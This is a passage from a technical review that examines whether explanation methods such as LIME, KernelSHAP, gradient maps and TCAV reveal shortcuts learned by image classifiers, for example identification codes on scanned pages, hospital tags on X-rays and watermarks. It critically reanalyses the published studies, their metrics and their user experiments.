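Text boxes did better than both kinds of superpixel on all four measures. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this mainly to the boxes matching the document's structure, but for stability, their results suggest that the number of regions matters more. The most stable explanations came from a plain 4 × 4 grid, which cuts through words and tables. When they kept the text boxes but added a 10 × 10 grid for the background, stability fell below that of SLIC, and it fell further with finer grids. They also found that stability decreased as the number of regions on a page increased, as expected from sampling error. A fairer comparison would set SLIC to produce as many regions as there are text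 boxes.

The insertion scores have a different problem. With text boxes alone, the background is not a region, so the insertion test presumably starts from a normal page with black rectangles over the text. With superpixels, it starts from an entirely black image. The page with black rectangles looks much more like a document, so restoring a few lines may be enough for the network to recognize it.

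One row of the table supports this. Adding the whole background as a single extra region, with the text boxes unchanged, reduced the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359, the worst in the study. But R² rose slightly, from 0.557 to 0.571. The large advantage of text boxes on insertion therefore depends heavily on whether the background can be hidden, and a better account of which text the network uses cannot explain all of it.

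R² is also hard to compare between methods that produce different numbers of regions. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC, although its explanations were much less stable and had the lowest insertion score. Overfitting could explain the higher R² if Quickshift produced many small regions and the researchers measured R² on the same samples they used for the fit. Even the surrogate for text boxes, with an R² of 0.557, leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained.

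### Whether LIME revealed the codes

Telnoff and colleagues then checked where each method ranked the identification code on 60 pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, LIME put the code among its five most important regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its lowest was 71. They conclude that SLIC hides the shortcut and text boxes reveal it.

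On a page with 75 regions, a code ranked at random outside the top five would have an average rank of about 40. If SLIC produced about that many regions, its explanations of the ten pages where the code ranked low therefore contained almost no sign that the code mattered.

But the comparison covers only pages where text boxes had already ranked the code first, so it was bound to favour them. Telnoff and colleagues do not report how SLIC ranked the codes on the other 45 pages. If SLIC had put the code in its top five on ten of these, which the published figures do not rule out, it would have highlighted the code on 15 of the 60 pages, the same number on which text boxes ranked it first. Someone who started from SLIC's 15 pages could then have concluded that text boxes missed the code on most of them. A fair comparison would include both methods' ranks on all 60 pages, or use pages chosen by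 a test that involves neither method, such as how far the score falls when only the code is erased.

The number of regions also affects the ranks. A random ranking would put the code first on about three of 60 pages if each page had 20 text boxes, and on about six if each had ten. The code ranked first on 15 pages, clearly more than either, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. But ranking first among 20 boxes is a weaker result than ranking first among 75 superpixels, and fifth place among 75 is a demanding standard for SLIC.

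Telnoff and colleagues attribute SLIC's low ranks to coarse superpixels that merge the code with the surrounding background and dilute its importance. This does not follow from how LIME calculates coefficients. Hiding a region that contains the code and some blank paper still removes the whole code. The region's coefficient should therefore include the full effect of the code under Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, plus or minus any effect of blackening the paper.

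Splitting the code would dilute its coefficient much more, as with the dog divided into four regions. If hiding the whole code lowers the score by 0.4 and SLIC has divided it among three regions, each part may get a coefficient of only 0.1. Telnoff and colleagues note that SLIC spread the code over several regions in one of their two example pages. In that case, the remedy would be to keep the code in one region, and making SLIC's regions smaller could worsen the problem.

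Text boxes keep the code in one piece, which helps with this shortcut. They would not reveal a shortcut in the background, such as the tone of the paper or a dark edge left by a particular scanner, because LIME gives the background no coefficient when text boxes are the only features. A user who chooses them is assuming that the important evidence is text.

Telnoff and colleagues also knew from earlier work that the codes were a shortcut, so when reading the explanations they could look for the code on each page and record its rank. Someone without this knowledge would see an invoice number highlighted on one page, a column heading on the next, and a string of digits in the margin of a third. If one explanation in four ranks the code first, a person who looks at five explanations has about a 76% chance of seeing at least one of these. But to recognize the shortcut, they would have to realize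 that different strings in different places are the same kind of thing and don't belong to the task. The study had no participants to show how often this happens.

Telnoff and colleagues did not measure how the network's score changed when only the code was erased from each of the 15 pages. For one example page, they infer from a large coefficient that the network relied almost exclusively on the code. The surrogate fits only moderately well, so the coefficient is weak support for that claim. Painting a code black also adds a dark bar to a light page, and some of the coefficient may reflect the bar's effect on the score. Painting over the code in white, as Larson and Leach did, would avoid most of this problem. This test would need only one extra query per page, and hiding another piece of text of the same size would provide a control.

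The network in this study probably used the codes to some extent, since it has the same architecture and training data as the ResNet-50 that lost 3.2 points when the codes were erased. That loss does not show that the code was the most important text on those 15 pages. The 25% share may also be unusual, because invoices, budgets and forms are easy to confuse and the codes could help to separate them.

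Larson and Leach have released versions of RVL-CDIP without the codes, which would allow a check for false alarms. Researchers could train a second ResNet-50 on the code-free pages, where it could not learn the shortcut, then use text-box LIME to explain its predictions on the original pages. If LIME still ranked the codes first on many pages, the ranking would reflect the black boxes or some other effect of the method rather than a learned bias.

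## Controlled tests of whether explanations reveal a learned bias

Several research groups have run such comparisons with shortcuts they planted themselves. They train one model on data in which an added feature predicts the label and another on data without that feature, then check that only the first model relies on it. Next, they test whether they can tell the two models apart from their explanations. Because they know which model relies on the feature, they can look for both misses and false alarms. These experiments complement Bilodeau and colleagues' worst-case theorem by showing what happens with trained networks.

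Two of the studies below tested LIME, and one of those also tested KernelSHAP. The other studies used different explanation methods, so their results apply to LIME and KernelSHAP only by inference.

### Making sure that the model uses the shortcut

A model may not learn to use a planted shortcut if the rest of the picture is enough to classify it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to separate birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97% of test pictures that showed only the background.

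This shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network ignored the animals. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on the same data did well on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together. An explanation that gives the dog some weight may therefore be right, although Adebayo and colleagues' ideal explanation gives it none.

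Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species, relabel each one by coin toss, and add a watermark to every photograph whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time, so one that reaches 95% on 200 test images must be using it. If they instead keep each original label with a probability of 0.7, a classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 70%.

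Another solution is to measure reliance directly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a shortcut *s* that accompanies class *c* in the training data:

score = P( f(x + s) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c )

Here *x* is an image without the shortcut, *x* + *s* is the same image with the shortcut added, and *f* gives the predicted class. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than *c*. If adding a tag moves 180 of them into *c*, the model's score is 0.9. The study counts a model as spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the planted shortcuts, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every planted shortcut and every class.

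These thresholds make the comparison clear, but they exclude models that rely only partly on a shortcut. Many real shortcuts, such as the identification codes on scanned pages, may have such partial effects, which would probably be harder to reveal with explanations.

### What LIME and KernelSHAP marked

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) used the birds and dogs to compare 15 explanation methods, including LIME (50 regions, 1,000 samples) and KernelSHAP (1,000 samples). They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how closely each map resembled an ideal mask that marks the whole background and none of the animal. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

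With the ideal mask, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, close to most of the gradient methods. With a more lenient mask, LIME scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP scored 0.78, which was the lowest of the 15 methods. The lenient mask weights each part of the background by the importance that the same method gives it when the animal is absent, so the score partly measures whether a method's explanations are consistent with each other. VarGrad, a gradient method, scored 0.075 with the ideal mask and 0.98 with the lenient one.

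Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can diagnose a spurious background. The evidence supports this for a large, visible background in images that contain it. However, the comparison includes no maps from a network that ignored the background, so it cannot show whether LIME would have marked the sky anyway.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME with its default settings and Quickshift superpixels. They also tested GradientSHAP, which they call SHAP. GradientSHAP uses the network's gradients, so the result does not describe KernelSHAP. They planted five kinds of artefact: blur around the edge of the picture, a darker centre, a vertical stripe of shifted colours, a vertical stripe of random pixels, and a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each with one kind of artefact and random labels, and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy.

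For each map, they calculated the share of the total importance that fell inside the area where the artefact could appear:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in the area / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here *sᵢ* is the importance of pixel *i*. The area includes every place an artefact could appear, because a network can also use an artefact's absence as evidence. Since nothing else predicts the label, the share should be close to 100%.

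No method, including LIME, consistently came close to 100%. GradientSHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% a random map would have scored. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the artefact, but for most combinations of method and artefact the share hardly rose or changed erratically.

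This measure penalises LIME heavily because small errors in many coefficients add up. Suppose an image has 60 superpixels of equal size, and the artefact exactly fills one that has a coefficient of 0.5. If the other 59 coefficients should be zero but have an average absolute value of 0.01 because of sampling error, the artefact's share is only 46%. A user who looked at the highest-ranked region would still find the artefact immediately. A low share therefore does not prove that LIME failed to point to the artefact, although a share near that of a random map would be a bad sign.

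Both studies trained convolutional networks on whole images, without a frozen encoder. Jain and colleagues found that black or grey patches disturb convolutional networks more than vision transformers, so LIME might perform differently on a transformer or on a head trained on embeddings.

### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations would help an engineer who does not know what to look for. They tested four methods that produce maps: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which changes how the network computes its gradients. They also tested concept activation with TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test LIME or KernelSHAP.

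The researchers planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children in the pre-puberty age group. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and averaged the results over five runs per condition.

For the maps, they used SSIM to calculate three measures:

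- The known-shortcut measure compares the spurious model's map of an image that contains the shortcut with an ideal mask that marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- The unknown-shortcut measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps of the same image without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual in the spurious model's map.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of the same image with the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the map looks similar whether or not the model relies on the shortcut.

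The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure and shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known shortcut, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
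| Unknown shortcut, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was present, and the results for the stripe were similar. They did badly on the blur. (Another table in the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur on what appears to be the known-shortcut measure, so this result is less certain.)

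The unknown-shortcut results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag when the user has only untagged images. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own guide, so the two models' maps did differ. Maps from two normal models trained with different random seeds might differ just as much, but the paper's tables do not include that comparison. The conclusion is still plausible because a map of an untagged image has no tag to highlight, so a user would have to notice something else odd in the map.

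The most worrying result is the false alarms, which the researchers measured by also comparing the normal model's maps of tagged images with the mask that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, these maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81, while the spurious model's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88. With the plain gradient, the normal model's maps matched the mask better than the spurious model's, 0.76 against 0.71, even though the normal model ignored the tag, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not infer much about whether the model relied on it.

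LIME might produce false alarms for a different reason. Covering the tag can change the score even of a model that ignores tags, an effect called missingness bias. The gradient results do not show how often this would happen.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested them as concepts, but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, statistical tests showed no difference between the spurious and normal models. TCAV seemed less prone to false alarms than the maps. For spurious models, more of the images that influence functions ranked near the top contained the shortcut, but the user had to start from a test image that contained it and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

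### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

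The images were computer-generated shapes, either flat (dSprites) or three-dimensional (3dshapes), and the shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, the study trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting weights. It used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier and from the other 30 to test it. The study tested integrated gradients, TraceInCP (which finds influential training images) and Concept Model Extraction (which reads concepts from the network's internal values), but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

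| Images and explanation method | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, influential images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| dSprites, concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes, influential images | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three methods separated the models better than chance. Integrated gradients separated them almost perfectly on 3dshapes, even using images that did not contain the shortcut and came from a class that never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use to tell the models apart.

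The result contradicts the 2022 study less directly than it may seem. The classifier learned from maps of 140 models, each labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all relied on the same shortcut as the models in the test. An engineer with one suspect model has no such collection, and would have to decide which shortcut to plant before building one. The classifier may also have learned a side effect of training on easier data rather than anything about the shortcut's location, which would explain why it succeeded on images unrelated to the shortcut.

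The reply makes a stronger case against SSIM. Cardozo and colleagues tested maps of pure random noise, which scored 0.97 on the known-shortcut measure and nearly 1 on the other two. Ideal maps scored between 0.99 and 1 on all three. However, Adebayo and colleagues report values close to zero for pairs of random images. The scaling of the maps could explain this conflict, because SSIM includes small constants that push the score towards 1 when both images have little contrast. The absolute values in such studies are therefore less reliable than comparisons made with the same settings.

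It is an open question whether a classifier could do as well with LIME maps. A LIME map has one number per region, and those numbers vary between runs, so it probably carries less information than a map with a value for every pixel.

### Signs of bias in a balanced model

The false-alarm problem also appeared in a test with photographs of people. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained AlexNet networks to distinguish doctors from nurses and varied the proportions of men and women in the training data. They tested TCAV and Grad-CAM, but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

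They inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps per model, 50 for each combination of gender and occupation. A map counted as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear associated with one gender. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the groups the training data favoured, such as male doctors and female nurses, and the other groups, such as female doctors and male nurses.

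| Men to women among doctors (reversed for nurses) | Accuracy gap (points) | Maps suggesting bias | Wrong predictions among those maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 38 | 19 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 40 | 13 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 32 | 7 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 36 | 8 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 38 | 14 |

The number of suspicious maps is almost useless for judging how biased a model is. The balanced model produced 32, and the model with the largest accuracy gap produced 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highest number came from a model with a gap of only 3.7 points. Someone who inspected only the balanced model would have found a possible sign of bias in about one in six maps.

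Tong and Kagal got better results by comparing the error rates of the favoured and disadvantaged groups among images with suspicious maps. The difference was 10.8 points for the balanced model and 59.6 and 39.3 points for the two most biased ones. But this calculation requires sorting the images by gender, and users who have done that can compare the groups' accuracy directly, without any explanations. Tong and Kagal accept that their measures do worse than manual labelling when only one attribute is of interest. They see more promise in using the maps to check several possible biases at once.

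The apparent false alarms in the balanced model's maps may not all have been false. When a map highlights a face, the network could have used gender, a surgical mask or the collar below the chin, and the map cannot show which.

### What people conclude from the explanations

Two studies asked people to judge models with planted shortcuts. Neither used LIME or KernelSHAP. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

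The median rating for a normal model was 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said this model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They more firmly rejected models with other faults, such as training on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut often predicts correctly, so users often have no wrong predictions to alert them.

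The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. The study also added a control condition that showed predictions without explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
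|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective for those with one. This is right if "effective" means that people reject the spurious model, but explanations did make participants without a warning more doubtful of it, though not enough to reject it. These participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one, and the differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the spurious model lower than the normal one.

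These results look worse than those of the husky and wolf experiment, but the tasks were different. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants how the classifier told the animals apart, which directs attention to its reasons. Someone asked for an overall recommendation also has to decide whether an odd map outweighs a list of correct predictions.

It is uncertain how far the two user studies apply to LIME. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) chose their three map methods to represent larger groups, and they placed LIME and SHAP with methods that approximate the gradient. But LIME's default samples are far from the original image, so its coefficients can differ greatly from the gradient. Its maps also show a few outlined patches instead of scattered pixels, which people may find easier to read. They would still have difficulty deciding whether a highlighted feature belongs to the task.

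### When the shortcut and the real feature share the same pixels

All the map methods show where the evidence is, which does not help if the shortcut is in the same place as the feature the model should use. Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) created a simple case with handwritten digits in *Caption-Driven Explainability*. In their training, validation and test data, every five was red and every eight was green. A ResNet-50 could therefore separate the digits by colour, although its task was to recognize their shapes. In the data representing the real world, the colours were random.

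LIME's explanations would not distinguish a classifier that uses colour from one that uses shape if the whole digit formed one superpixel. Suppose both classifiers give a red five a score of 1 for "five", and both give 0 when LIME hides the digit. The digit then gets a coefficient of 1 in both explanations, and both surrogates have an R² of 1. Both explanations are correct, because each classifier's evidence is in the digit. A green five would distinguish the classifiers, since only the colour-based classifier's score would drop to 0.

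Smaller superpixels would not solve this. They might change the two maps differently, because any piece of the digit shows its colour, while recognizing its shape may take several pieces. But a user would still have to infer that the model used colour from a pattern of coefficients that could have other causes.

Koller and colleagues instead used CLIP to describe the evidence in words. Each filter in a convolutional network produces an activation map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. They replaced 3,840 activation maps in CLIP's image encoder with the maps that correlated best with them among the ResNet-50's 22,720. They then measured how the replacement changed the similarity between the digits and captions about colour or shape. The dominant concept was colour for the original network and shape for a new network trained on grey versions of the digits.

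The method therefore identified the planted bias, but the test covered only two digits and two colours. Koller and colleagues claim that the method improves on maps of important pixels, but they report no results for methods that produce such maps, including LIME and KernelSHAP. The argument that a map of locations cannot name a colour is sound without that comparison. The method also needs someone to write a caption about colour, so it tests for biases the user already suspects.

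The replacement may also miss a bias in an embedding-based classifier, because it uses activation maps from the convolutional layers and leaves out the final layer that makes the decision. In the wolf classifier, for example, the bias was in the logistic regression, so replacing CLIP's activation maps with the encoder's would give the same result whatever the regression had learned.

In less artificial cases, a bias and legitimate evidence often share the same pixels. In another of Tong and Kagal's tests, the networks separated basketball players from volleyball players, and jersey colour was one of the possible biases. Tong and Kagal counted a highlighted jersey as a sign of colour bias, but the jersey's cut or the name printed on it could be legitimate evidence for the sport. The blurred background in the 2022 study has the same problem, because the blur covers whatever else the background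 shows. LIME would make this case worse by default, because it fills hidden regions with their average colour, and a model that relies on smooth backgrounds may respond just as strongly to the filled regions.

### Conditions for finding a shortcut

The tag and the blur differ in size and in whether they share pixels with other content, as well as in visibility, so visibility alone may not explain why explanations work better for the tag. Zhou and colleagues tested visibility separately by changing the strength of each artefact in five steps while keeping its area the same. For example, they printed the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. Only GradientSHAP on the watermark gave consistently higher shares as visibility increased. LIME's results showed no consistent trend, although the researchers had expected that Quickshift might miss a faint artefact when dividing the image. Visibility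 may therefore affect how a person reads the map more than it affects the map itself.

The size and shape of a spurious signal matter to LIME because it scores superpixels rather than individual pixels. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study provides some indirect evidence from ACE, a method that divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and it was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. If LIME's segmentation algorithm also merged the tag with its surroundings, the merged region could still get a high coefficient, but the user would see a larger patch and might not suspect the tag. A long stripe is a harder case because, like the snow in the wolf example, it can run through many superpixels that each get a small coefficient. The gradient methods marked the stripe about as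 well as the tag, but they give every pixel its own value, so their success may not carry over to LIME.

Suspecting a particular shortcut helps users choose what to explain as well as interpret the result. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and explain the score of the class that the shortcut accompanies. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checking that the planned explanation method highlights that feature. This is a sensible precaution for any shortcut that the user can imagine and plant. If LIME fails this check, a LIME map of the real model that doesn't highlight the shortcut is not evidence that the model ignores it.

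Finally, the inspected image has to contain the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although the network used both to decide. They point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily create one, just as it could not add snow to van Busschbach's husky photograph. This makes rare shortcuts easy to miss. If a tag appears on 5% of a hospital's X-rays and an engineer explains ten at random, the chance that none has a tag is 60%.
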